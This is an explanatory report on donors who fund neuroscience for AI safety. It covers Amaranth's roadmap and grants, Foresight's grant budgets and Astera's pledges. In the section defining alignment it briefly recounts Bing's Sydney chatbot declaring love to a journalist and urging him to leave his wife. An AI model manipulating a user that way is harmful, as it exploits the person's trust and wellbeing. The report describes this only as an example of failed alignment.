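# Philanthropic funding of neuroscience for AI safety

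## Why donors pay for brain research to make AI safer, and which money counts

A few donors fund neuroscience because they think it could help make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. They pay for research roadmaps, small grants, maps of brain wiring, AI models that predict brain activity, and early attempts to simulate whole brains. The main donors are the Amaranth Foundation, the Foresight Institute and the Astera Institute. They differ enormously in size, and also in how explicitly they cite AI safety as their reason.

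James Fickel, an early investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, founded the Amaranth Foundation to speed up research on neuroscience and longevity. According to its undated web page *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience*, the foundation has "donated and committed" over $50 million in the past few years. That sum covers brain aging and the genetics of centenarians as well as NeuroAI, research that uses neuroscience and AI to inform each other. Recipients include E11 Bio, which develops cheaper ways to map brain wiring, and the Enigma Project at Stanford, which trains AI models on recordings of animals' neurons.

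The Foresight Institute makes much smaller grants. Its call for proposals, *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025), offered $4.5–5.5 million a year across four focus areas, only one of which concerned brains. Its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* gives the same range, which a reader could easily mistake for the neurotechnology budget alone. For 2026, the grants listing fundsforNGOs gives a total of about $3 million, again for all areas.

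Astera works on a larger scale. Jed McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, set it up in 2020 with the biologist Seemay Chou. It promised more than $600 million over ten years for its neuroscience program (Astera Institute, *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program*, 2025). Two months later, McCaleb promised over $1 billion, also over a decade, for artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on principles from the brain (*Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, 2026). AGI means AI that can do most tasks as well as a person can. *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (Forbes, 2026) treats the two sums as separate.

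Astera's two pledges come to about $160 million a year if spread evenly, compared with a few million a year for everything Foresight funds. So any estimate of what donors spend on neuroscience for AI safety depends mostly on whether it includes Astera's money.

### The terms

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable future ones. Alignment is the part of it that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Patrick Mineault, who leads Amaranth's NeuroAI work, gives an example of failed alignment in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* In February 2023, Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared its love to a *New York Times* columnist and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Sydney could do only limited harm because it could only talk. Mineault worries about systems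 with the same kind of fault that can also act on their own.

Developers cannot look up why an AI system behaved as it did, because nobody wrote its rules by hand. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted little by little. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such a network and why it produces its outputs. Neuroscientists face a similar problem in living tissue and, as Mineault points out, they started on it decades earlier.

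A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the connections between them. Connectomics is the work of making such maps. By 2025 researchers had completed connectomes for a roundworm and two adult fruit flies, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*.

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a brain's components and internal dynamics as well as its outward behavior. A chatbot that only wrote exactly like a particular person would not qualify. An emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity, and a way to model the brain digitally. Nobody has yet recorded individual spikes from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

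### The reasons donors give

Human brains are the only working example of general intelligence, and people often cooperate, cope with unfamiliar situations and understand what others mean. If researchers understood the mechanisms behind these abilities, they might be able to copy them into machines. Foresight Institute gives this reason for its neurotechnology grants, and a long roadmap from Amaranth examines the options. Mineault's most concrete example comes from vision. A small, carefully chosen change to a photograph can make an image classifier mistake his chihuahua for a microwave, and larger datasets have not fixed the problem. He also concedes that much about humans is unsafe, so he wants to copy only selected traits. The argument holds only if the good traits come from mechanisms that researchers can find in time, separate from the bad ones and build into an AI system.

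A narrower argument is that brain research could help engineers give AI systems motivations modeled on human social drives. Developers train AI systems partly with reward signals, scores that push a system toward some behavior and away from other behavior. Brains produce reward signals too. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, attributes them to a "steering subsystem", chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he argues that connectomes, or maps of the brain's wiring, would help explain how this subsystem produces human social instincts. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, hope that such maps could supply a "reference design" for the motivations of AI systems. They note that nobody has yet mapped the full reward circuitry of a single mammal. The argument holds only if advanced AI learns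 from rewards in roughly the way brains do, and if wiring maps reveal enough about social drives for engineers to build something similar.

In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone grants that Byrnes's model is of little use to AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design. He adds that even a perfect account of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

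Emulation has a different appeal because it might produce a digital mind that is human from the start. When the Foresight Institute launched its AI safety grants, it hoped that faster progress on emulation would change the order in which technologies arrive. Its *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety* suggests that the presence of "aligned software intelligence" could reduce the risk from unaligned AGI. Its 2025 call describes emulations as "human-like intelligences that are interpretable and alignable" and also invites "lo-fi" versions, which learn from behavioral and neural data instead of faithfully copying the brain's structure. This case for funding emulation holds only if an emulated person is more trustworthy than other advanced AI and arrives early enough to make a difference. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*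 disputes both points.

These reasons do not all favor the same projects, and one donor may see another's safety project as a hazard. Byrnes wants researchers to work out the hypothalamus and brainstem first and the cortex much later, because he thinks knowing how the cortex learns would help people build AGI before they know how to give it good motives. But the Astera Institute's *Neuro-AI* program studies the neocortex to find principles that could go into human-like AGI.

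### Whose motive decides

The simplest way to sort the money is by the funder's stated purpose. Explicit safety funding is money whose funder gives AI safety as the main reason for the grant or program. The Foresight Institute's neurotechnology grants are the clearest example, though they fit this definition less well than they used to. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, with a deadline of October 31, 2026, lists whole brain emulation under "AI-first science", a heading for work that a good transition to advanced AI would make possible. Reviewers still judge proposals by their effect on existential risk from AI, so the grants probably still count as explicit safety funding.

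Mixed-purpose funding is money whose funder gives AI safety as one of several reasons, along with others such as health or basic science. Amaranth's NeuroAI grants are an example. The foundation describes its mission as longevity and neuroscience, and it also employs Mineault to look for a path to safe AI by learning from the brain. A grantee's description of the work does not change how the funding is classified. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* presents its model as a general-purpose tool for understanding brain function, but this is not evidence of why Amaranth paid for it.

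Funding is recipient-argued when the recipient cites AI safety but the funder is not known to have done so. Suppose a health agency paid for a mouse connectome to improve autism treatment. Marblestone and Payne could sincerely argue that the map would help with alignment, but their argument would not make the agency a safety donor.

The boundaries between classes of funding are blurry, partly because the field is small. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which launched E11 Bio, the laboratory Payne runs. Amaranth Foundation funds E11 Bio and has Marblestone on its advisory board. A funder in that position may well share a recipient's reasoning without ever publishing it. Foresight Institute lists Payne among its past grantees, so E11 Bio has drawn on both explicit and mixed-purpose funding. The classes therefore have to apply to the money rather than the project.

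### A hard case: Astera's $600 million

Astera's promise to Tsao's neuroscience program is the largest sum whose classification is open to serious argument. The Astera Institute announcement opens with the basic-science question of how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behavior. It then lists three lines of inquiry that success would open: AI that is far more efficient and "naturally aligned with human cognition", a theory of consciousness, and new medical devices, such as a visual prosthesis that would give blind people vivid sight.

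"Aligned with human cognition" does not necessarily describe a safety aim, because a machine could represent objects and plans much as people do and still pursue goals that nobody intended. Based on the December announcement alone, a strict reader could decide that none of the $600 million counts as AI safety funding.

McCaleb's post of February 2026 makes that harder. It describes the neuroscience and AGI divisions as two programs "in tight integration" and says brain-inspired work might address two sets of challenges. One is the unsolved safety and alignment problems of current AI. The other is about capability: long-range planning, continuous learning and learning from few examples. In *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint*, he also told Forbes that people would have a better chance of understanding an AI that worked more like a human brain.

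Astera's structure suggests that safety is not its main reason for funding neuroscience. The Astera Institute's *Neuro & AGI* overview warns of a real risk that AI could destroy what humans care about, but it divides the work into separate programs for neuroscience, neuro-AI and AI safety. The largest effort in the safety program, according to the institute's *AI Safety*, is Simplex, a group looking for a general theory of how artificial and biological networks organize information. Astera justifies the neuro-AI program on the grounds of efficiency and the neglect of alternative designs. It also doesn't quite say anywhere that safety is the main reason for the neuroscience money, as one would expect if it were.

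The $600 million seems to be mixed-purpose funding, with safety as a minor and rather indirect motive. The $1 billion also seems mixed-purpose, although McCaleb states the safety motive more openly there. Astera has not published a percentage, so assigning a specific share of the total to AI safety, such as a third, would be a guess.

### Grants, investments and promises

A grant is money that the funder does not expect to get back. Amaranth's sister organization, Starbloom Capital, invests in longevity biotechnology, NeuroAI and other new industries. Starbloom invests for a return, so its money does not count as philanthropy, even if Fickel hopes that both organizations will lead to safer AI. Astera hires scientists and runs its own research programs. That spending is philanthropic, but most of it will never appear as a grant.

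Government money needs a separate column because it is not philanthropy and is large enough to obscure the private figures. The BRAIN Initiative, a US federal program for neuroscience and neurotechnology, had a budget of $321 million in fiscal year 2025, down from $680 million in 2023, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding*. Donors who fund brain research to make AI safer rely on tools that this public money helped create.

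It also matters whether the money has been paid, and none of the headline figures here is purely a record of payments. Marblestone and Payne ask Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of male and female mice, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. The work would be done by a focused research organization, a time-limited nonprofit that is run like a start-up and builds one scientific tool or dataset. If granted, the $150 million would be government money. Astera's two sums are pledges over a decade. Together they equal about 40% of the donor's fortune, which comes from cryptocurrency and which Forbes estimates at about $3.9 billion. Amaranth's "donated and committed" figure combines payments and pledges, and Foresight's annual range is a budget.

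Regranting, or passing on money from larger donors as smaller grants, can inflate a total further. Foresight began this way, and *Launching Foresight Institute's AI Grant for Underexplored Approaches to AI Safety* describes its plan to regrant $1–1.2 million a year. Adding the original donor's gift to Foresight's grants would count the same dollars twice.

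## The Amaranth Foundation's roadmap and grants

James Fickel funds longevity and neuroscience through the Amaranth Foundation, using money from his early investment in Ethereum. Of the five main recipients the foundation names, Impetus Grants and the SuperAgers cohort focus on aging. The other three, the Enigma Project, E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech, build tools for studying brains, which is the work connected to AI safety.

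*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of more than 100 pages, is the foundation's fullest explanation of how neuroscience connects to AI safety. The authors thank Fickel for his support and vision in "advancing neuroscience and AI safety", which is fairly good evidence that safety is one of his own motives.

The three lead authors worked at Amaranth. The other authors included Andreas Tolias, who directs Enigma, Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, and Adam Marblestone, who advises the foundation. So it isn't surprising that the projects they recommend look a lot like those Amaranth funds. They did seek outside criticism, including from Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher.

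The roadmap sorts its proposals into three categories that DeepMind published in 2018. Robustness means an AI system handles unexpected inputs. Specification means it does what people meant, even if they expressed it badly. Assurance means people can check whether it is working as intended.

The roadmap grew from seven proposals to eight, so descriptions of it give different totals. The first version, by Mineault and colleagues, is dated November 27, 2024, and summaries written at the launch give its total of seven. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, then joined the authors and contributed an eighth proposal, on training AI in stages that follow evolution. The foundation counts eight paths, which matches the revised version.

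### A worked example: copying the robustness of vision

The first and most concrete proposal concerns doctored images like the one that makes a classifier mistake a chihuahua for a microwave. Engineers can partly protect a classifier through adversarial training, which means training it on many such images, but this takes a lot of computing. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust classifiers for two standard sets of tiny images took about as much computing as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people.

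Their alternative starts with a brain digital twin, a model that learns from recordings to predict how particular neurons respond. Researchers show an animal thousands of images while recording from its visual cortex, then train a network with two parts. A shared "core" turns each image into a set of features, and a separate "readout" for each neuron weighs those features to predict how strongly the neuron will fire. Researchers could use an accurate twin to study how the brain sees so reliably, or to help train a classifier.

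To find out how much recording this would take, the authors pooled results from ten studies and fitted a curve:

$$FEVE = \sigma(a \log t + c)$$

Here *t* is the recording time, *a* and *c* are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. FEVE, or "fraction of explainable variance explained", measures how much of a neuron's response the model predicts, leaving out random noise that no model could predict.

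The authors extrapolated the curve and estimated that a model would reach 80% after 3 hours of recording in the primary visual cortex of a macaque monkey, 8 hours in the same area of a mouse, and 26 hours in V4, a later stage of the macaque's visual system. A session with Neuropixels, silicon probes that record many neurons at once, lasts at most three or four hours, so the macaque's primary visual cortex would take one session and V4 would take several days. These are best-case figures, because the test images resembled the training images.

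Longer recordings from a neuron can't make up for a bad core. The authors' fuller formula includes the core's quality, R²:

$$FEVE = R^2_{core}\,\sigma(a \log t + b \log R^2_{core} + c)$$

If the core can account for only 60% of the response, the model can't exceed 60%, however long the recording. Cores also improve slowly. In data from mice, the coefficient on recording time was 1.13 for readouts, while the corresponding coefficient for the core was 0.15. But researchers can train one core on recordings from many animals. In one experiment, a core trained on eight mice and about 66,000 neurons needed 16 minutes of data from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes of data from that mouse alone.

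Building the twin therefore looks feasible, at least for mice and monkeys, but it is much less clear that a classifier would inherit the brain's robustness. The roadmap identified no attempt to train a network purely to imitate neural data at scale and then try to fool it. Several groups had added neural data to the training of ordinary classifiers, with encouraging results, but had mostly compared them with classifiers that had no protection.

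A simulation provided a fairer comparison, using a robust artificial network as a stand-in for the brain. A "student" network learned to copy both the answers and the internal activity of this "teacher". With the smallest training set, an ordinary student got 45% of doctored examples right, a student that copied the teacher's activity got 62%, and one given adversarial training got 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point to adversarial training alone. Real brain recordings are noisy, and in a second simulation the benefit of copying the teacher's activity shrank and eventually vanished as noise was added to that activity.

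Mineault and colleagues conclude that neural data offers only a "rather narrow" direct path to more robust AI. They still hope that digital twins could filter out the noise, or that a better understanding of the brain could inspire new defenses. They say researchers still need to show doctored images to animals and record how their neurons respond.

This result is discouraging for the best-developed of the eight proposals, although a real brain may have defenses that the stand-in lacked. Even if the proposal worked, an AI system that no doctored photograph can fool could still pursue goals that nobody intended.

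### Simulating a whole brain

Other proposals aim to reproduce an entire brain, in the hope that a simulated person would have human values and behave in ways that other people can understand. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* acknowledges an obvious weakness in this approach, since human motives include aggression and a desire for power. But it argues that a simulation would be worth building if it were safer than the other routes to AGI, even if it weren't perfectly safe.

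One approach is to build an "embodied digital twin". Researchers would train a model to predict an animal's brain activity and behavior from one moment to the next, much as a language model predicts the next word, and then give the model a simulated body. A virtual rat trained to imitate real rats has already developed internal activity similar to that in the rats' movement circuits.

Data is the main bottleneck. Public archives hold around 100,000 hours of neural recordings of all kinds, but single-neuron data is scarce for most species. In DANDI, a large public archive, ten datasets account for more than 94% of the single-neuron data, and most of those datasets come from zebrafish and mice.

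A deeper problem is that an embodied twin would be a neural network trained in much the same way as today's chatbots. The roadmap suggests that brain data and a body might push it toward safe behavior, but concedes that this depends on "assumptions that are difficult to evaluate".

The other way is a full brain emulation, which the roadmap calls a biophysically detailed model. This is the only proposal with detailed cost estimates, which vary widely. If a single mouse brain were mapped with electron microscopy, checking the wiring map by hand would take 300,000 to 1 million person-years. A human map would cost about $20–59 trillion.

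Newer methods give each neuron a molecular barcode that an ordinary light microscope can read. If the barcodes make checking by hand unnecessary, a mouse map might cost $7 million, plus $10 million for equipment. The authors think a human map could cost less than $1 billion and be feasible in under ten years. That seems optimistic even on their own numbers. A human brain is about 1,300 cubic centimeters, so the price would have to fall below roughly $770,000 per cubic centimeter, while they project only "below $1M" for the improved method.

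A wiring map is also far from enough to build a working simulation, because it usually doesn't show how strong the connections are, how they change with learning, or how chemicals in the brain alter them. Computing power also limits simulation. Simulating one second of activity in 30,000–50,000 detailed neurons takes about 500 hours on a single processor core, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Simpler model neurons need far less computing, but nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation requires.

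### Learning from people and from evolution

AI developers already train their systems on what people write and which answers they prefer. Brain recordings might add information about how people reach decisions, including moral judgments they find hard to explain. The roadmap therefore proposes giving AI systems extra training (fine-tuning) on brain data to address specification and robustness.

Brain data is slow and expensive to collect. Mineault and colleagues use 10 bits of information per second as their benchmark because it is one estimate of the limit for a wide range of human behavior. The best implanted electrodes in their survey reached about 13 bits per second, and functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, reached about 7. Behavior is much cheaper to record, so brain data would have to reveal something that behavior doesn't to justify the expense.

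So far the evidence is mixed. Speech models fine-tuned on brain scans of people listening to stories got better at several language tasks. But researchers who fine-tuned language models on scans of people making moral decisions, which are much more relevant to AI safety, found no benefit. They suspect they had too little data.

Amaranth's grant to Forest Neurotech is relevant to this bottleneck. Forest is a nonprofit that develops ultrasound devices for imaging and stimulating the brain, mainly to treat brain disorders. Sumner Norman, a co-founder, commented on a draft of the roadmap. The roadmap recommends ultrasound imaging because it could cover large parts of the brain, but the result in its survey was only 0.087 bits per second, less than a hundredth of the benchmark. The grant counts as mixed-purpose funding, and its medical benefits seem much closer than any benefit to AI safety.

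Researchers could also learn from human behavior without recording brains. Some of the roadmap's authors, several of them from the research organization Basis, propose a "cognitive architecture" with three linked models. One would predict what people do in a task, another would generate a readable program to explain it, and the third would infer how a mind with limited time would reason through that program. Engineers could inspect each model separately, which would help with assurance.

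The obstacles are the cost of collecting enough data and the work of creating a new programming language, a job the roadmap compares to building PyTorch, a standard tool for making neural networks. The roadmap also proposes collecting data on tasks where people easily beat AI, though such tasks were easier to find in 2024 than they are now.

Zador proposes training AI agents in roughly the order animals evolved their abilities. They would start with movement, then learn to combine their senses, deal with predators, cooperate and use tools. Each generation would pass on a compressed version of what it had learned, as a genome does. The human genome holds about a gigabyte of data, far too little to specify every connection in the brain, so it has to encode general rules. Zador expects similar compression to remove "alien errors", mistakes that no person or animal would make, such as labeling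 a cow on sand as a camel.

Zador illustrates the value of stages with arithmetic. Finding the one correct sequence of 20 left-or-right choices could mean trying 2<sup>20</sup> paths, or about a million. Four known waypoints would divide the search into five stages of four choices each, with at most 5 × 2<sup>4</sup> = 80 paths to try. But this works only if somebody already knows the waypoints, and he says researchers still need to design and test the sequence of tasks. The result also might not be friendly, since evolution produced aggression as well as cooperation.

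### Motives and interpretability

The proposal closest to alignment is to identify the brain's objectives. Engineers train a neural network to minimize a loss function, which measures how badly the network is performing. If the brain has an equivalent, researchers might find it and build the desirable parts into AI. This overlaps with Steven Byrnes's idea of copying social drives from the brain's steering subsystem, which Mineault and colleagues describe but do not evaluate separately.

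They explain the appeal with a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. Many human drives weaken as people satisfy them. Water, for example, is very rewarding to a thirsty person but stops being so once they have drunk enough. An AI system with such drives would find each additional paperclip less rewarding.

Very different goals can fit the same brain data. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts. Vision scores on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares AI models with brains, barely changed in six years. Researchers could instead infer rewards from behavior, but the standard methods work only in simple settings. Scientists also know much less about social drives than about hunger,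 although social drives matter more for alignment.

The last proposal applies neuroscientists' methods to interpretability. Researchers in both fields look for the input that most excites a neuron, switch off parts of a network to see what changes, and break complicated activity into simpler components. AI researchers have a big advantage because they can read every connection and repeat an experiment exactly. Many neuroscience methods exist to deal with noisy and incomplete recordings, a problem that AI researchers don't have.

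The authors concede that interpretability researchers may already have absorbed many of the useful ideas from neuroscience. They see more unexplored potential in neuroscientists using AI interpretability tools on digital twins. This could be very good for neuroscience but would help AI safety only indirectly.

### Seven years or three

Mineault and colleagues recommend several large projects for the next seven years, including better devices for recording from brains, virtual animals, a simplified simulation of the whole mouse cortex, and large models trained on neural data from many species. AI safety funders are one of the roadmap's two intended audiences, but the list doesn't include cost estimates. Mineault and colleagues also argue that these tools would speed up neuroscience in any case, which is a reasonable argument for funding them and also a reason to classify the money as mixed-purpose.

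The most general concern in the roadmap is that neuroscience may advance too slowly to keep up with AI. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. The computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. According to the roadmap, enough money and coordination could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years, which would still be much slower than the growth in AI computing power.

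In 2025 Amaranth published a request for information on what neuroscience could do if AGI arrived within about three years, less than half the time the roadmap allows. At the growth rates in the roadmap, three years would bring about 1.5 times as many neurons per electrode recording and less than four times as many per imaging session, while AI computing would grow by a factor of 12 to 64. Most of the roadmap would come too late. The best candidates would be projects that can start with existing data, such as fine-tuning language models on brain scans.

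A request for information gathers ideas and commits no money. Amaranth does not seem to have announced any grants that came out of it.

### The Enigma Project and Metamorphic

Enigma is the Amaranth grant that most closely follows the roadmap's vision proposal. It launched in partnership with imec, a Belgian chip research institute, according to foundation news reproduced in Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*. Researchers simultaneously record an animal's neural activity, what it is looking at and how it behaves. In Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, the team contrasts building one general model with the usual practice of proposing a theory and designing an experiment to test it.

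Stanford says Enigma's models have about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which makes them small compared with leading chatbots. The team has increased its graphics processors from 8 to 64 as its data has grown. Mineault, quoted in *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, calls Enigma's dataset the largest functional atlas ever collected and credits new Neuropixels probes with a fourfold increase in throughput.

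*AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes the best evidence for the method, a *Nature* study by Tolias's group. Eight mice watched scenes from action films such as *Mad Max* while the researchers recorded their neurons, which produced over 15 hours of data in total. They chose action films because movement strongly activates a mouse's visual system. Cameras tracked the animals' eyes and behavior. The team trained a core model on all the data, then adapted it to individual mice with a little extra training.

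The twins accurately predicted how neurons would respond to new videos and to still images, even though they had been trained only on responses to videos. The researchers also used one mouse's twin to predict the locations, types and connections of thousands of neurons, although it had been trained without anatomical data. They checked these predictions against electron microscope images of the same mouse's visual cortex.

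The study supports the approach that Amaranth backs, but Bai does not list Amaranth among the study's funders. Those funders are mostly public agencies, including the US National Institute of Mental Health and the European Research Council.

It also shows how far the approach is from alignment. A model of a mouse's visual cortex contains little or nothing about social motives. By Byrnes's reasoning about the cortex, Enigma might do some harm by speeding up AGI. The counterargument is that AI built on well-understood brain mechanisms would be easier to inspect. Tolias hopes to design AI that is "smarter, more efficient, and inherently interpretable", according to the Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D*, but only the last of those goals is clearly about safety.

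People who had worked on Enigma later helped found a company, Metamorphic. Its founding team also includes veterans of Neuropixels and of MICrONS, the project that produced the electron microscope images in the *Nature* study. In a job advertisement, the company describes training large models on continuous neural data to develop "new approaches to intelligence", drawing on what makes the brain efficient, flexible and robust. Robustness is one of the roadmap's safety goals, but efficiency and flexibility would mainly make AI more capable. The roadmap favors projects that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, and a company in a competitive market has less reason to be so selective.

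### How much of Amaranth's money is for AI safety

Amaranth once reported a total of "over $50 million", but later reported nearly $100 million in grants, plus more than $250 million in investments made with Starbloom Capital. The later grant total presumably includes the earlier $50 million. Starbloom's investments are not philanthropy, so they don't count toward Fickel's donations.

The distinction between giving and investing is not very sharp at the Amaranth Foundation. It has the same chief operating officer as Starbloom, and one biography on its website calls it a "family office" (a firm that manages one family's wealth). The site also describes the foundation's support for Enigma, E11 Bio and Forest as "investments".

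Private foundations in the United States must file a public return that lists their grants, but the returns filed as "Amaranth Foundation" seem to belong to a different organization. Granted AI's *Amaranth Foundation* describes a charity that received its tax ruling in 1994, long before Ethereum existed, and has made 319 grants worth $1.5 million in total, with a median of $500. Grantable's *Amaranth Foundation* lists Joan M. Moran, who is not on Fickel's team, as trustee. Fickel may give in his own name, through a company or through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose individual donors do not appear in public filings.

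Amaranth does not seem to have published how much it paid for Enigma, or a breakdown of its grants by cause. Only the roadmap, Mineault's job and the request for information clearly have AI safety as their main purpose, and they probably cost little compared with the large science grants. The support for Enigma, E11 Bio and Forest also has other purposes. Its total must be below $100 million because the foundation also funds research on aging, but the available information does not allow a more precise estimate.

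## Grants from the Foresight Institute and other AI safety funders

The Foresight Institute gives much less to neuroscience than Amaranth does, but its reasons for funding it are easier to establish. Foresight is a San Francisco nonprofit that grew out of *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology. It launched an AI safety grant program in August 2023, and brain research has been one of the program's focus areas from the start.

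### How Foresight raises and awards the money

The Foresight Institute regrants money it receives from donors. In its early days, the program relied on a recurring donation of about $1 million a year. Foresight mentioned this donation in a request for more funds on Manifund, a public fundraising website, but did not name the donor.

The Foresight Institute's current program has more backers. *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists private funders, the technology company Protocol Labs, and two investment firms, Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital. The Nodes are hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that offer grants, office space and computing power. They also support longevity research and nanotechnology, so their backers may not care much about AI safety, whereas the first donor gave specifically to the safety grants.

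Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) is open to individuals, teams and organizations, though companies must explain why they need a grant. Reviewers first check that a proposal is within scope. At least three technical advisors then assess it, and Foresight interviews the applicant for 15 minutes. The criteria include how much the project could reduce existential risk from AI and whether it could reach concrete milestones in one to three years. Foresight welcomes speculative projects but excludes general alignment research, noting that many other funders already focus on it.

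Three years is a short time in neuroscience, and Amaranth's roadmap covered seven. In its neurotechnology call, Foresight Institute therefore favors shortcuts, such as "lo-fi" emulations, over "costly long-term research".

Foresight's grants are small, typically ranging from $10,000 to over $300,000 in 2025. For the 2026 Nodes, the usual maximum fell to $100,000, which might pay one researcher for a year. Foresight usually pays the whole sum at once but may split a large grant into installments that depend on progress. It limits overhead to 10% of direct research costs.

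### How much goes to brain research

Foresight's annual budget covers all its focus areas, which were at first neurotechnology, computer security, and safe interactions among many AI systems. In late 2024, Foresight raised the total to $1.5–2 million and added a fourth area, for automating research and forecasting (*New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*). The budget more than doubled in 2025. The budget for the Nodes was then smaller, although the number of areas had risen to seven.

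Foresight does not seem to have published a separate budget for neurotechnology, so the table's estimate for the area is a rough guess that assumes Foresight divided the money equally.

| Announcement | Annual budget, all areas | Number of areas | Equal share for neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 launch | $1–1.2 million | 3 | $0.33–0.4 million |
| Late 2024 | $1.5–2 million | 4 | $0.38–0.5 million |
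| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | 4 | $1.1–1.4 million |
| 2026 Nodes | about $3 million | 7 | about $0.4 million |

Foresight's 2024 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, gives a partial picture of how it divides its grants. Foresight gave $778,845 to organizations in the United States that year. Three of the recipients look connected to brain research: the University of Pennsylvania ($100,000), Neurotrust ($50,000) and the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies ($50,000). Together they received about 26% of the money, close to the 25% that an equal split among four areas would give.

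The return describes each of these payments only as a "research grant". The link to neuroscience is inferred from Foresight's publicity about the projects of researchers at those institutions. Foresight also gave $596,000 abroad and $93,500 to individuals in the United States, and either sum could include more neuroscience funding.

Counting grants suggests a wider range, from about a fifth to a half. In early 2025, the Foresight Institute newsletter *Fast Grants in Longevity Biotechnology & Molecular Nanotechnology* announced six new AI grants, three of them for neuroscience. The October 2026 edition of the institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists 30 past grantees, about six of whom study brains or animal behavior. These counts ignore grant size, and the list of 30 may include only the best-known grantees. A quarter to a third seems a reasonable estimate for the years before the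 Nodes.

The announced budgets are probably higher than what Foresight paid. On its fundraising page, *Fund the science and technology of the future*, the Foresight Institute says it has awarded $2–5 million a year in AI safety grants since August 2023. But its 2024 tax return reports $1.47 million for grants of every kind. In 2023 the whole organization spent $2.62 million, according to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, including about $656,000 on salaries, so its grants that year must also have come to less than $2 million. Installments that Foresight promised in one year and paid in another might explain some of the gap.

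A much larger budget for 2025 is plausible. Foresight's revenue rose from $3.6 million in 2023 to $9.4 million in 2024, including one non-cash gift of nearly $4.5 million (possibly cryptocurrency, which Foresight accepts). Assets that donors had restricted to particular uses grew from $0.4 million to $4.2 million. But during 2025, Foresight said it was changing the focus of its neurotechnology grants and would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third quarter, so it may have spent less than an equal share on neurotechnology that year.

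Recorded payments for the early years plus equal shares of the 2025 and 2026 budgets total roughly $2 million for neuroscience. About three-quarters of that is announced budget, so the true figure could easily be lower.

In its Manifund request, Foresight said it had funded ten projects for a total of $440,000, often at the bottom of the range that applicants requested, and that those projects could have used $2.4 million well. It had also turned away 12 projects it considered worthy, which had requested between $890,000 and $3.1 million in total. A shortage of that size suggests that money limited its grantmaking more than the supply of ideas did, at least across the three areas together, although Foresight had a reason to stress its need because it was asking for funding.

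Foresight requested up to $3 million, with a goal of $1 million. It planned to spend 20% of the money on administration, so reaching the goal would have added about $270,000 for neurotechnology if it split the rest equally. The total excludes these amounts because they are part of a funding request.

### What the neuroscience grants paid for

One ambitious project aims to simulate the complete brain of *C. elegans*, a roundworm with about 300 neurons. Scientists have mapped the worm's wiring, but the map doesn't show how each neuron turns the signals it receives into the signals it sends. Ed Boyden of MIT and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania want to measure this "input-output function" for every neuron.

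Foresight Institute describes a collaboration of three groups. One would speed up electrical recording from neurons, another would collect molecular data, and a third would combine the results in computer models. The researchers could find out which cells cause which responses by controlling individual neurons as well as recording from them. Foresight's grant was seed money for a much larger project. The $100,000 payment to the University of Pennsylvania in 2024 may have been for this work, though the tax return doesn't name Kording.

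According to Foresight, the project could contribute to safety by informing whole brain emulation and by revealing principles of computation that would make AI more predictable. The first is easier to believe, because if researchers can't simulate a worm's 300 neurons, they have little chance with a human brain. But a simulated worm would have nothing like human values, so the benefit to safety depends on a long series of later successes.

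Boyden is also working with Uwe Kortshagen of the University of Minnesota on making living brains more transparent. Brain tissue scatters light, which limits how deep a microscope can image. The researchers plan to develop silicon nanoparticles that reduce the scattering without harming the animal. If they succeed, neuroscientists could image much more of a living mammal's brain at once, which emulation would require. The tool would also be valuable to people with no interest in AI, so the grant counts as AI safety funding only because of Foresight's motive.

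A third project is based more directly on the brain's structure. PK Douglas, who is affiliated with Neurotrust and University College London, is designing a computing model based on "canonical microcircuits", small patterns of connected neurons that recur across the cortex. The model is meant to link three levels at which scientists explain a brain: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. Neurotrust's $50,000 was probably for this or a closely related project.

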